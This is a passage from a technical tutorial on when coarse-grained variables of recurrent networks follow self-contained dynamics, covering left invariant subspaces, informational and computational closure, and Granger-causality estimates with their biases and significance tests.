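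Their explanation is that one linear rule cannot describe reaches in eight directions. They report that the norm of $A$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, was 1.06 with a single direction and 1.01 with two or more. This is weak evidence because a pure rotation also has norm 1. A simpler cause may be the sampling rate. A hand moves very little in 10 milliseconds, so its present position is nearly the best forecast of its next one, whatever the neurons are doing. This would also explain why the shuffles made no difference. Slowly changing outputs of an artificial agent could produce the same result, and the same shuffles would reveal this.

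## What it means for a coarse variable to be self-contained

In terms of probabilities, a macroscopic variable $Y$ is self-contained if

$$p\big(Y(t+1)\,|\,Y(t), Y(t-1), \dots\big) = p\big(Y(t+1)\,|\,X(t), X(t-1), \dots\big)$$

Since $X$ determines $Y$, the history on the right contains everything in the history on the left. Researchers call such a variable *dynamically independent* or *informationally closed*, and often write the condition as $I(Y(t+1); X^{\text{past}}\,|\,Y^{\text{past}}) = 0$. Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the past of $X$ adds about $Y(t+1)$ once the past of $Y$ is known. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the condition holds if the best linear forecasts from the two histories agree.

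The definition compares two forecasts but does not require either to be accurate, so a variable that is pure noise can satisfy it. This simple form of the definition also treats the network's inputs as noise.

### A network of two units

Take a network whose hidden state follows

$$X(t+1) = W X(t) + \varepsilon(t+1), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

with fresh, independent noise in both units at every step. The obvious coarse variable is the sum of the two activations. Adding the rows of $W$ shows that the expected next sum is $1.0\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$. The hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a sum of 1, but the expected next sum is 1.0 after (1, 0) and 0.8 after (0, 1). Earlier values of the sum give some hint of which state the network is in. They cannot settle it, because new noise keeps changing how the total divides between the units. The sum therefore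 has no law of its own.

Now count unit 1 twice. The expected next value of $2x_1 + x_2$ is

$$2(0.8\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2) + (0.2\,x_1 + 0.7\,x_2) = 1.8\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2 = 0.9\,(2x_1 + x_2)$$

Apart from noise, this variable is multiplied by 0.9 at every step, regardless of how the activity is divided between the units. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ also follows its own law, with a factor of 0.6.

### Left invariant subspaces

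The same calculation works for any number of units and any $Y = LX$. Multiplying the update rule by $L$ gives $Y(t+1) = LW X(t) + L\varepsilon(t+1)$. If some $m \times m$ matrix $G$ satisfies

$$LW = GL$$

then $Y(t+1) = G\,Y(t) + L\varepsilon(t+1)$, and $Y$ is self-contained.

The converse also holds if the noise reaches every direction of the hidden state. The noise $\varepsilon(t)$ does not affect any value of $Y$ before $Y(t)$, so the history of $Y$ reflects it only through $L\varepsilon(t)$. Its contribution to the forecast of $Y(t+1)$ is $LW\varepsilon(t)$. If $Y$ is self-contained, a fixed matrix must turn $L\varepsilon(t)$ into $LW\varepsilon(t)$ for every value of $\varepsilon(t)$, which implies the equation above.

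For $Y$ to be self-contained, multiplying any row of $L$ by $W$ must give a linear combination of the rows of $L$. The rows then span a *left invariant subspace* of $W$. A candidate $L$ can be tested with a matrix $M$ whose rows span the directions at right angles to the rows of $L$, which are the details that $Y$ discards. The test is whether $LWM^{\mathsf T} = 0$, which means that the discarded details do not affect the next value of $Y$. The sum fails this test, because $L = (1, 1)$ and $M = (1, -1)$ give 0.2. The variable with $L = (2, 1)$ passes, because $M = (1, -2)$ gives zero.

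At scale 1, the solutions are the left eigenvectors of $W$, which are easy to confuse with the right eigenvectors. For the eigenvalue 0.9, the left eigenvector is (2, 1), so the variable weights the first unit twice as heavily as the second. The right eigenvector is (1, 1), a pattern of activity that keeps its shape as it decays. $W$ turns the hidden state (1, 1) into (0.9, 0.9), which can make the plain sum look like the right variable. Numerical libraries usually return right eigenvectors by default, so the analyst should transpose the matrix first.

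### When coarse-graining and time evolution commute

Without noise, $LW = GL$ means that letting the full network take a step and then computing $Y$ gives the same result as computing $Y$ first and then applying $G$. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) builds a general account of levels of description on this condition. If $\phi$ is the microscopic rule and $\pi$ computes the coarse variable, there must be a coarse rule $\psi$ with $\pi\phi = \psi\pi$. These maps don't have to be linear, because the condition requires only that any two hidden states with the same $Y$ have successors with the same $Y$.

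Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, apply the continuous-time version to weights during training instead of activations. Their smallest network multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $w$, and training pushes the product towards 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have product 1, but the product initially rises at a rate of 2 from the first pair and 4.25 from the second, so its value alone doesn't determine how fast it changes. Adding $a^2 + w^2$ as a second variable gives a closed law, but then there are as many variables as weights. In a larger case with a real reduction, 15 averages reproduced the outputs of a 720-parameter network during training with an error of about $10^{-13}$. The law for those averages holds as long as no hidden unit switches on or off for any of the training inputs.

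For continuous activity without noise, the commuting condition is also the safer definition, because the information measure can diverge. The two conditions are not equivalent in this case, because a variable can be perfectly predictable from several of its past values but not from just one, as the average is in the noiseless three-unit network.

### The Markov property

A variable is *Markov* if its present value predicts its future as well as its whole history does. A variable with $LW = GL$ is both Markov and self-contained, but a coarse variable can be Markov without being self-contained. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a four-state example.

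Suppose a process has four states. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The coarse variable is A in states 1 and 2, and B in states 3 and 4. If the process starts in a random state, an observer who sees only the letters sees a sequence of fair coin tosses. Past letters don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is trivially Markov. But someone who knows the state can predict the next letter with certainty, because states 1 and 3 always lead to A, and states 2 and 4 always lead to B.

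A variable can also be self-contained without being Markov. Suppose four states follow each other in a fixed cycle, $a \to b \to c \to d \to a$, and the variable has the value A in states $a$ and $b$ and B in states $c$ and $d$. Its sequence of values is then AABBAABB, repeating. The last two letters determine the next one, but the last letter alone does not.

Atay and colleagues derive an identity that explains both cases. For a microscopic process that is itself Markov,

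$$I(Y';X\,|\,Y) = I(Y';Y^{\text{earlier}}\,|\,Y) + I(Y';X\,|\,Y, Y^{\text{earlier}})$$

where $Y'$ is the next value. The left side measures how much the hidden state adds to the present value of $Y$ alone. It splits into what the earlier values of $Y$ would have supplied and what no history of $Y$ can supply.

| Example | Hidden state adds to present value | Earlier letters supply | Only the hidden state supplies |
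|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Four-state cycle | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

A variable is Markov if the middle quantity is zero, and it is self-contained if the last quantity is zero. The left side being zero is a stronger condition that guarantees both properties.

Papers use the name "informational closure" for both the stronger and the weaker condition. Atay and colleagues use it for a zero on the left side, as does *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014), which credits the idea to 2006 work by Bertschinger and others. Rosas and colleagues use the variable's full history, as the definition here does. The difference matters because a test that uses only one past value of $Y$ would reject the cycle.

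### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues want to characterise coarse variables that resemble software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on the details of the transistors. Rosas and colleagues formalise this independence from low-level detail in three ways.

*Informational closure* extends the definition used so far to every future horizon. In stationary activity, this adds no further requirement, because one can build a forecast several steps ahead from one-step forecasts.

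*Causal closure* compares two groupings of histories, one for the full activity and one for $Y$. In each grouping, two histories belong to the same group if they give the same forecast for the entire future of $Y$. The variable is causally closed if both groupings make the same distinctions. They do in the four-state cycle, because each of the four states corresponds to one pair of final letters. They differ in the coin example, where the full activity yields two groups ("A comes next" and "B comes next") and the letters yield only one.

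*Computational closure* compares two groupings of histories. Histories of the full activity $X$ are grouped by what they imply about all later $X$, and histories of the coarse variable $Y$ by what they imply about all later $Y$. $Y$ is computationally closed if the group containing the history of $X$ always determines the group containing the history of $Y$. The machine that generates $Y$ is then a simplified version of the machine that generates $X$.

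Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For variables computed from the present hidden state, either one implies computational closure, but the converse is false. The coin tosses are computationally closed without being self-contained, because all their histories fall into a single group, which any grouping determines trivially.

Recordings alone do not justify the word "causal." Rosas and colleagues note that the groups support claims about interventions only if the analyst observes the whole system and its probabilities stay the same under intervention. Otherwise, the groups are a best guess based on prediction, and perturbing the network can test that guess.

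Their results also imply that self-containment should carry over better than the Markov property to episodes that begin differently, because it depends mostly on the transition probabilities. In the coin example, the Markov property depended on the starting distribution. If the example starts in state 1 instead of a random state, the second letter is certain to be A.

### Why self-containment can be cheap

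Levels of description with simple and accurate laws seem to be rare in nature. Jost (2015), in *Object oriented models vs. data analysis*, gives the example of the nerve impulse, which has a precise deterministic model at the level of the cell but not of molecules or tissue. But a fitted linear model can have many exact laws for reasons unrelated to the network.

Suppose an analyst fits an autoregressive model with one past step to recordings of 64 units. The fitted matrix has left eigenvectors, as every square matrix does. If its eigenvalues are all real and different, there are 64 self-contained variables at scale 1 and 2,016 at scale 2, one for every pair of eigenvectors. The same would be true of a model fitted to weather records or to a trajectory with shuffled rows. The variables follow exact laws because of the model's form, so that exactness is not evidence about the network.

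Complex eigenvalues remove some of these variables. The two coordinates in the plane of a complex pair are self-contained together, but no single direction in that plane is. Barrett and colleagues had already pointed out that several variables can be jointly independent of the microscopic detail when each alone is less independent. A matrix with at least one real eigenvalue still has a self-contained variable at every scale below $n$, but a matrix whose eigenvalues are all complex has them only at even scales.

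With more past steps the situation reverses. The same weights must now satisfy $LA_kM^{\mathsf T} = 0$ for every coefficient matrix $A_k$. Let $W$ from the two-unit network be the matrix for the latest step, and let the step before it contribute

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left eigenvectors of $A_2$ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of $W$ are (2, 1) and (1, −1). The two matrices share no left eigenvector, so this small addition leaves no self-contained weighted sum.

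Counting equations shows that the example is typical. $L$ contains $mn$ weights, but recombining its rows only changes the coordinates of $Y$, so only $m(n-m)$ numbers are free. Each past step contributes $m(n-m)$ equations, so one step gives as many equations as unknowns and two steps give twice as many. Except in special cases, an autoregressive model with two or more past steps therefore has no exactly self-contained variable at any scale.

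Fitting both models to the same recording could therefore give exact laws at every scale with the first and none with the second. It is better to ask how small the dependence on the detail can be, and whether it is smaller than the same search would find in control data.

### State-space models

In a state-space model, a past innovation affects later activity through the latent state. The matrix $CA^kK$ gives its effect $k+1$ steps later. After rescaling the activity so that the innovations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $Y = LX$ is self-contained when

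$$LCA^kKM^{\mathsf T} = 0 \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, r-1$$

This means a surprise in the discarded directions does not affect $Y$ at any later step. Checking $r$ values of $k$ is enough, because higher powers of an $r \times r$ matrix are linear combinations of the lower ones.

For a typical model with $r > 1$, there are only two ways to satisfy these equations:

- $LC = 0$. The latent state does not show up in $Y$, so $Y$ consists entirely of unpredictable noise. Such weights exist if $m \le n - r$.
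- $KM^{\mathsf T} = 0$. The discarded directions never update the latent state, so $Y$ retains everything needed to track the whole of it. This requires $m \ge r$.

| Units $n$ | Order $r$ | Scales with exactly self-contained variables |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | All: pure noise up to scale 54, whole latent state from scale 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 to 3 (noise) and 7 to 9 (whole latent state) |
| 10 | 10 or more | None |

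The case of 64 units and order 10 is less impressive than it looks. Every self-contained variable at scales 1 to 9 is noise. From scale 10 upwards, some carry the entire latent state, but such variables must exist because the model has only ten latent dimensions.

An autoregression with one past step is one of the exceptions to the last row. It is a state-space model with $r = n$, but it has self-contained variables at nearly every scale. Its readout $C$ equals its transition matrix $A$, and its gain $K$ is the identity, whereas these matrices are unrelated in a typical state-space model.

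### The predictor state

If a macroscopic variable may depend on past as well as present activity, a state-space model provides a self-contained one without any search. This is the *predictor state* $\hat z$, the estimate of the latent state in the innovations form. Its next value depends only on its present value and the innovation $\varepsilon(t)$, which cannot be predicted from the past of $X$ if the model is correctly specified. By construction, older activity cannot improve the forecast of $\hat z(t+1)$ once $\hat z(t)$ is known. The predictor state plays the same role as the groups of histories in Rosas and colleagues' definitions, since it keeps only the past information that matters for forecasting.

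The predictor state need not be simpler than the recording. In the earlier example of the sum of two modes, the recording has one dimension and the predictor state has two. The construction fails if the model is wrong, because past activity then partly predicts the innovations. Checking for correlations between successive innovations can reveal this.

A discovery would therefore concern $r$ and the quality of the fit, not whether the predictor state is self-contained. One example would be a model with only five latent dimensions that forecasts the activity of a network with hundreds of units about as well as a much larger model does, on trajectories not used in the fit.

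Another real finding would be a part of the latent state that evolves independently of the rest. Self-contained variables that are neither pure noise nor a copy of the full latent state require $A$ and $KC$ to leave the same proper subspace invariant, so that the discarded latent dimensions do not affect $Y$ either when $A$ advances the latent state or when the gain corrects it. Two unrelated matrices almost never share such a subspace, so finding one that holds approximately across several fits would suggest that the network contains a module that influences the others but receives no input from them.

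### Quantities that never change

The constant variable, which equals 1 whatever the hidden state, meets the definition perfectly, and Rosas and colleagues list it as the trivial case. Quantities that stay constant during each run but differ between runs, like the total momentum of an isolated galaxy, are more awkward. They are also self-contained, because one past value predicts them exactly. In a noiseless linear network, they correspond to left eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1.

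A system can have many variables that are self-contained only because they never change. *Lie Meets Network Dynamics* (2026) reduces a network described by $2n$ equations to four macroscopic variables, exactly and for any $n$. The other $2n - 4$ dimensions are constants of motion, so a network with $n = 1{,}000$ has 1,996 constants and four variables that change. The constants still matter because averages of them set the coefficients in the law that the four variables follow. This law is fixed within a run but can differ between runs.

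Methods that reward prediction tend to select such constants. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026), which recovers a pendulum's state variables from simulated video, notes as a possible limitation that static or slowly varying image features can be highly predictive without being part of the dynamics.

In recordings of agents, it helps to check how much a variable varies within episodes. If it does not vary, its prediction error is zero with or without the full history, and the ratio of the two errors is undefined. Subtracting each episode's mean removes these constants, but an analyst should inspect them first, because they might carry information. For example, a GRU unit whose update gate stays at zero holds one value for an entire episode, and that value might encode the goal the agent is pursuing.

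### Nested variables

Self-containment passes up through levels. Suppose $Y$ is self-contained with respect to $X$, and a still coarser variable $Z$, computed from $Y$, is self-contained with respect to $Y$. Then $Z$ is self-contained with respect to $X$. The full history of $X$ forecasts $Y$ no better than the history of $Y$ does. As $Y$ determines $Z$, the same is true of forecasts of $Z$. And the history of $Y$ forecasts $Z$ no better than the history of $Z$. In the linear case the proof takes one line. If $L_1W = G_1L_1$ and $L_2G_1 = G_2L_2$, then

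$$L_2L_1W = L_2G_1L_1 = G_2L_2L_1$$

This *transitivity* lets an analyst search in stages, looking for coarser variables within one that has already passed the test. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) uses the related fact that a variable that is self-contained with respect to $X$ is also self-contained with respect to any intermediate variable that determines it, even if the intermediate variable itself fails the test.

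Mixing self-contained variables is less safe than nesting them, because the result may not be self-contained. In the two-unit network, $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are both self-contained, but their sum, $3x_1$, is not, because the next value of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$.

Rosas derives hierarchies of self-contained variables from symmetry. If swapping certain microscopic states leaves all transition probabilities unchanged, a variable that ignores the difference between those states is self-contained, and larger sets of swaps give coarser variables. He demonstrates this with a Hopfield network, a recurrent network that stores patterns and settles into the one most like its starting state. The network had 20 × 20 neurons and stored 24 patterns, the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. The overlaps between the network's state and the stored patterns form one level of the hierarchy.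 Ignoring rotation leaves the letter and whether it is mirrored, and ignoring reflection as well leaves only the letter.

These variables predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings with the same number of values. This supports self-containment only indirectly, because it does not show whether knowing all 400 neurons would have improved the forecasts further. The mathematical argument treats each neuron's input as a function of the overlaps alone, which is exact only if every neuron feeds its own activity back to itself. Rosas sets those self-connections to zero, so the overlaps' next values also depend slightly on individual neurons' activity, and the overlaps are only approximately self-contained.

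## Measuring dependence on the detail with Granger causality

Exactly self-contained variables are rare in fitted models, so an analyst needs to measure how far a variable is from being self-contained. *Granger causality*, which econometricians developed from a proposal by Norbert Wiener, provides this measure. One process Granger-causes a second if the pasts of both together forecast the second better than its own past alone. Here, Granger causality measures how much the past of the full hidden state $X$ improves forecasts of the macroscopic variable $Y = LX$ made from the past of $Y$.

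### The test

First predict $Y(t)$ from its own past and compute the covariance matrix of the errors, $\Sigma_{\text{red}}$, for the *reduced* model. Then predict it again with the past of $X$ added, which gives $\Sigma_{\text{full}}$. The dynamical dependence of $Y$ on the detail is

$$F = \ln\frac{|\Sigma_{\text{red}}|}{|\Sigma_{\text{full}}|}$$

where the bars denote determinants. For a variable of scale 1 these are simply the two error variances. Extra information cannot make the best linear forecast worse, so $F$ is never negative, and it is zero when the two forecasts are equally good. Recombining the rows of $L$ multiplies both determinants by the same factor, so $F$ does not depend on the coordinates chosen for $Y$. Barrett and colleagues proposed this use of $F$ as a measure of how much a macroscopic variable depends on microscopic ones, and suggested looking for the variables that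 minimise it.

At scale 1, $e^F - 1$ is the fraction by which the error variance rises when the analyst predicts $Y$ from its own history alone. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the next value of the sum of the activations, $s$, depends on their difference, $d$, as well as on the current sum. Specifically, $s(t+1) = 0.9\,s(t) + 0.1\,d(t)$ plus noise and $d(t+1) = 0.6\,d(t)$ plus noise. Using Barnett and Seth's closed formula for pairs of this form, the error variance of the reduced model is 1.0155 times that of the full model. So $F$ is 0.015, and an analyst who ignored the individual units would predict the sum only slightly less accurately.

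As with causal closure, the word "causality" refers only to prediction. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) acknowledge this limit in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. The word is even less apt for a macroscopic variable, because $Y$ is computed from $X$ and so is not a separate thing that $X$ could act on.

### Transfer entropy and the Gaussian assumption

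*Transfer entropy* makes the same comparison in terms of uncertainty. It is the entropy of $Y(t)$ given its own past, minus its entropy given the past of $X$ as well, and it equals the conditional mutual information that defined self-containment earlier. A Gaussian vector with $m$ dimensions and covariance $\Sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln|\Sigma| + \tfrac m2\ln(2\pi e)$. Subtracting one such entropy from the other cancels the second term and leaves

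$$T = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{|\Sigma_{\text{red}}|}{|\Sigma_{\text{full}}|} = \tfrac12 F$$

With natural logarithms $T$ comes out in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits.

The proof by Barnett and colleagues assumes that the values of the processes at any finite set of times are jointly Gaussian. This is a much stronger condition than a bell-shaped histogram for each unit. They also report preliminary work indicating that a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process must be linear, in which case there is no nonlinear dependence that $F$ would fail to measure.

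A GRU's activations stay between −1 and 1 if they start there, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian. $F$ is still a well-defined comparison of linear forecasts, but it can disagree with the transfer entropy in either direction, for reasons related to nonlinear dynamics. Estimating transfer entropy directly would avoid the Gaussian assumption, but it is difficult. The simplest estimators divide the range of each variable into bins, and with 64 units nearly every combination of bins would be empty. Barnett and colleagues also note that these estimators often fail to converge to the right value.

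### The state-space recipe

For a state-space model, the calculation of $F$ has five steps:

1. Fit $A$, $C$, $K$ and $\Sigma$, the matrices of the innovations form. The eigenvalues of $A$ and of $A - KC$ must all have magnitude below 1, and $\Sigma$ must be invertible.
2. Form the reduced model by multiplying the observation equation by $L$:

$$\hat z(t+1) = A\hat z(t) + K\varepsilon(t), \qquad Y(t) = LC\hat z(t) + L\varepsilon(t)$$

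3. Solve the Riccati equation for $P$:

$$P = APA^{\mathsf T} + K\Sigma K^{\mathsf T} - G\,\big(L(CPC^{\mathsf T}+\Sigma)L^{\mathsf T}\big)^{-1}G^{\mathsf T}, \qquad G = (APC^{\mathsf T} + K\Sigma)L^{\mathsf T}$$

4. Set $V = CPC^{\mathsf T} + \Sigma$.
5. Compute

$$F = \ln\frac{|LVL^{\mathsf T}|}{|L\Sigma L^{\mathsf T}|}$$

Here $P$ is the covariance of the error in estimating the predictor state $\hat z$ from $Y$ alone. With the full history of $X$, that error would be zero. The numerator $LVL^{\mathsf T}$ is therefore the sum of $L\Sigma L^{\mathsf T}$, the prediction error that remains even with the full history of $X$, and $LCPC^{\mathsf T}L^{\mathsf T}$, the error added by not knowing $\hat z$.

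$P$ is $r \times r$ regardless of the number of units, so the calculation takes little compute when the model order is small. *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (2015) develops the same approach in parallel. The method also works with autoregressive models. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) converts each fitted autoregression to innovations form and obtains the reduced model by solving one Riccati equation.

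### An example with two variables

Take a network of two units,

$$x_1(t) = a\,x_1(t-1) + b\,x_2(t-1) + e_1(t), \qquad x_2(t) = e_2(t)$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noises of variance 1 and $a$ lies between −1 and 1.

The first example, $Y = x_2$, is independent noise at every step, so no variable's history helps to predict it. Both error variances are 1, so $F = \ln 1 = 0$.

For $Y = x_1$, a forecaster who knows both units can subtract $a\,x_1(t-1)$ and $b\,x_2(t-1)$, leaving only $e_1(t)$ with variance 1. A forecaster who knows only the history of $x_1$ can subtract the first term but has no information about the second, because $x_2(t-1)$ has not yet affected $x_1$. What remains is $b\,e_2(t-1) + e_1(t)$, with variance $1 + b^2$. Hence

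$$F = \ln(1 + b^2)$$

which is 0.01 at $b = 0.1$, 0.22 at $b = 0.5$ and 0.69 at $b = 1$. The last value corresponds to a transfer entropy of half a bit per step. The coefficient $a$ drops out because both forecasters can use it.

The recipe gives the same answer. Written as a state-space model, the network has $\Sigma = K = I$ and

$$A = C = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1+b^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

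for $L = (1, 0)$. The zero in $P$ means that the forecaster knows the previous $x_1$ exactly, and the 1 is the whole variance of the unseen $x_2$. Substituting this $P$ into the Riccati equation returns the same matrix. For $L = (0, 1)$, the product $LC$ is zero, so the latent state does not reach $Y$ and $F$ vanishes whatever $P$ is.

If $a$ is not zero, $a\,x_1 + b\,x_2$ also has $F = 0$, even though it includes the unit that scored 0.69. This combination is the best forecast of the next $x_1$, and apart from noise it shrinks by the factor $a$ at every step.

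$F$ can also be broken down by frequency to show whether the detail matters more for slow or for fast fluctuations of $Y$. The average over all frequencies is $F$. *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators* (Gutknecht and Barnett, 2019) gives a formula for two-variable networks. For $x_1$ at $b = 1$, the result is 0.69 at every frequency. For the sum $s$ in the earlier two-unit network, it is 0.061 for the slowest fluctuations and 0.004 for the fastest. In a linear model, the dependence cannot be exactly zero over a whole band of frequencies unless it is zero at every frequency.

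### A strong influence can have a small F

In the example, $F$ reflects the full strength of $b$ only because $x_2(t-1)$ is uncorrelated with $x_1(t-1)$. When the discarded detail is correlated with $Y$, the history of $Y$ already contains part of the same information, which lowers $F$. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) calculates by how much. It defines the response as the squared effect of a typical fluctuation in the source on the next value of the target, divided by the target's noise variance. For a two-variable system with one past step, the rise in error variance, $e^F - 1$, is the response times $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between source and target. At a correlation of 0.95, the rise is less than a tenth of the response.

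In scans of ten people's brains, each divided into 80 regions, the one-step Granger measure was on average 39.4% below the response when the reduced model contained only the target regions. It was 73.0% below when the model also contained all the other regions.

The smaller number is the right one for judging self-containment, which depends on whether the detail improves a forecast that already uses the history of $Y$. However, a small $F$ does not imply that intervening to change the detail would leave $Y$ unchanged.

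### Why one fit is better than two

Comparing the residuals of two regressions, one on the past of $Y$ and one on the past of $X$, can give a biased estimate of $F$ because the two models usually need different numbers of past steps. In the earlier example of a slow and a fast mode, one past step is enough for the separate modes but not for their sum. The error variances there were 0.94 with both modes known and 1.005 from the sum's whole history, so the true value is $F = \ln(1.005/0.94) = 0.067$. Two regressions with one past step each would give $\ln(1.02/0.94) = 0.082$, and more data would not correct the error.

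Adding past steps to both regressions reduces this bias, but it also gives the full model coefficients it does not need, and their sampling errors make the estimate of $F$ noisier. If $Y$ is exactly self-contained, it needs no more past steps than $X$ does, so the problem disappears. The bias therefore distorts the size of real dependencies more than it creates false ones. This distortion still matters when an analyst ranks many candidates by $F$, since each would need its own number of steps. Barnett and Seth warn that fitting the two regressions separately can even produce negative values for some frequency-resolved versions of $F$.

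The recipe avoids these problems by deriving the reduced model from the full one. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) applies a related idea to nonlinear predictors. It trains one joint network and compares its residuals under different input-layer configurations, without training a separate reduced model.

### Testing an estimate against zero

Estimates of $F$ are almost never exactly zero, even when the true value is zero. The full model fits chance patterns in the detail that appear to improve its predictions, so the estimate is biased upwards.

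When both autoregressions use the same $p$ past steps and the true value is zero, the estimate multiplied by the number of time steps $N$ follows, in large samples, a chi-squared distribution with $pm(n-m)$ degrees of freedom. The estimate's bias is therefore $pm(n-m)/N$. With 64 units, a variable of scale 2 and five past steps, there are 620 degrees of freedom, so a recording of 10,000 steps gives an average estimate of 0.062 even though the true value is zero. In the two-variable example, that would correspond to a real coupling of $b = 0.25$. An estimate has to exceed about 0.068 to be significant at the 5% level.

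Gutknecht and Barnett proved that when the analyst fits one autoregression and derives the reduced model from it, the distribution becomes a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, with weights that depend on the true coefficients. They conjecture from extensive simulations that no weight exceeds 1, which would make the bias no larger than with two regressions. For $Y = x_2$ in the example, their formula gives a single weight of $1/(1+b^2)$, so at $b = 1$ the bias is half as large.

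To use this distribution in a test, the analyst sets the estimated influence of the detail on $Y$ to zero, keeps every other coefficient, and computes the weights from the resulting model. The false alarm rate then converges to the chosen level, provided that the criterion for choosing $p$ selects the right number as the sample grows. This holds for the Bayesian information criterion but not for the popular Akaike criterion.

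Gutknecht and Barnett leave the distribution of estimates from state-space models as an open problem. Barnett and Seth found that a gamma distribution fitted their simulated estimates closely, but an analyst with a new recording would still not know which gamma distribution to use. The analyst can instead use *surrogate data*, which are copies of the recording altered to remove the dependence. The analyst repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of model order, on several hundred copies and counts how often $F$ is at least as large as in the original recording.

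Shuffling $X$ to make these copies would also destroy $Y$, because $Y$ is part of $X$. One option is to split each hidden state into $Y$ and the discarded directions, then combine the $Y$ of one episode with the discarded directions of another. However, these surrogates also remove any influence of $Y$ on the detail, even though self-containment permits that influence. In the example with $Y = x_2$ and $b = 1$, the true distribution has weight 1/2 but the recombined data have weight 1. The threshold is then twice as high as it should be, which makes real dependencies easier to miss.

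Drift can cause the opposite error. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) tested transfer entropy between the actions of learning agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. All the agents explored less as training went on. At a nominal 5% level, tests with shuffled surrogates gave false positives for 100.00% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another. Shifting one series in time instead of shuffling it hardly helped. Discarding the early part of training lowered the rates to 3.05% and 11.8%, and shuffling only within blocks of training time lowered them to 5.25% and 5.50%.

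The same happens with any two series that drift, so freezing the weights is not enough if the activity still changes systematically over an episode. Shuffling within blocks also has limits. With four learners in the first game the rate was 9.80%, and the test can miss a real influence that changes slowly, because the surrogates can contain it too.

### Absence of evidence

Finding no significant dependence is a poor reason to call a variable self-contained, because a short recording can give the same result for variables that are not. The sum in the two-unit network has a true $F$ of 0.015. A test with two regressions would detect this in about 25% of recordings with 100 steps and about 98% of recordings with 1,000 steps. An analyst could therefore make more variables appear self-contained by collecting less data. With a very long recording, even an $F$ of 0.00001 becomes significant.

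An *equivalence test* instead puts the burden of proof on the claim that the variable is self-contained. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses the largest dependence that would be negligible, say $F = 0.01$, which at scale 1 is a 1% rise in error variance. The variable passes only if the data rule out anything larger. In the same two-regression setting, a 100-step recording passes at the 5% level only if the estimate is below about 0.0001, which happens just 8% of the time when the true value is zero. With 1,000 steps, an estimate below 0.0023 is enough, and a truly self-contained variable passes 87% of the time. For state-space estimates, resampling whole episodes gives an approximate upper limit on the dependence to compare with the bound. The choice of bound is a matter of judgement, but readers can see what was chosen.

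Prediction on held-out episodes is a useful second check. Fitting noise lowers the full model's error on its training data and raises it on new data by a similar amount. If the detail were irrelevant in the case with 620 degrees of freedom, the log ratio would average about +0.062 on the training data and −0.062 on the held-out data. A clearly positive value on held-out episodes is good evidence that the detail matters.

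Reporting how much predictive accuracy a summary loses is often more informative than reporting only whether it is self-contained. In *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, the two-number summary recovered the pattern of changes in the system's state with a correlation of 0.565, compared with 0.717 for the full hidden state. The summary was clearly not self-contained, but it retained a good part of what was predictable.

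### Networks without noise

Neuroscientists and economists can assume that their systems are noisy, but a trained network with frozen weights and fixed inputs computes each hidden state exactly from the previous one. A good enough full model therefore has an error close to zero, which sends the denominator in $F$ to zero and $F$ to infinity, however unimportant the missing detail may be.

Sometimes the numerator is also zero. In the noiseless three-unit network, the last three values of the average determine the next one exactly, so $F$ is the logarithm of $0/0$ and its computed value depends only on rounding errors. A linear model of a noiseless GRU does leave errors, but these are approximation errors, and $F$ only compares their sizes in the two models.

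The divergence is easy to reproduce in the two-variable example. Keep the variance of $e_2$ at 1 and think of it as a varying input that reaches $x_1$ one step late. Now shrink the variance of $e_1$, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$:

| Variance of $e_1$ | $F$ for $x_1$ | Variance explained by own past | Variance explained by full past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 81% | 90.5% |
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 81% | 99.8% |
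| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 81% | 99.998% |

The forecast from the history of $x_1$ is equally good in every row. $F$ grows only because the full forecast approaches perfection.

**Counting inputs as noise.** The simplest remedy is to record the network while its inputs vary and withhold those inputs from both forecasters. The full model then can't predict each new input, so its error stays above zero. But the inputs may not affect every direction of the hidden state. The maze agent of Li and colleagues saw nine cells at a time, and to a first approximation nine numbers can move the hidden state in at most nine directions. A variable that the inputs don't affect still has an infinite $F$. Once an agent repeats the same loop, its inputs also become predictable and the noise disappears.

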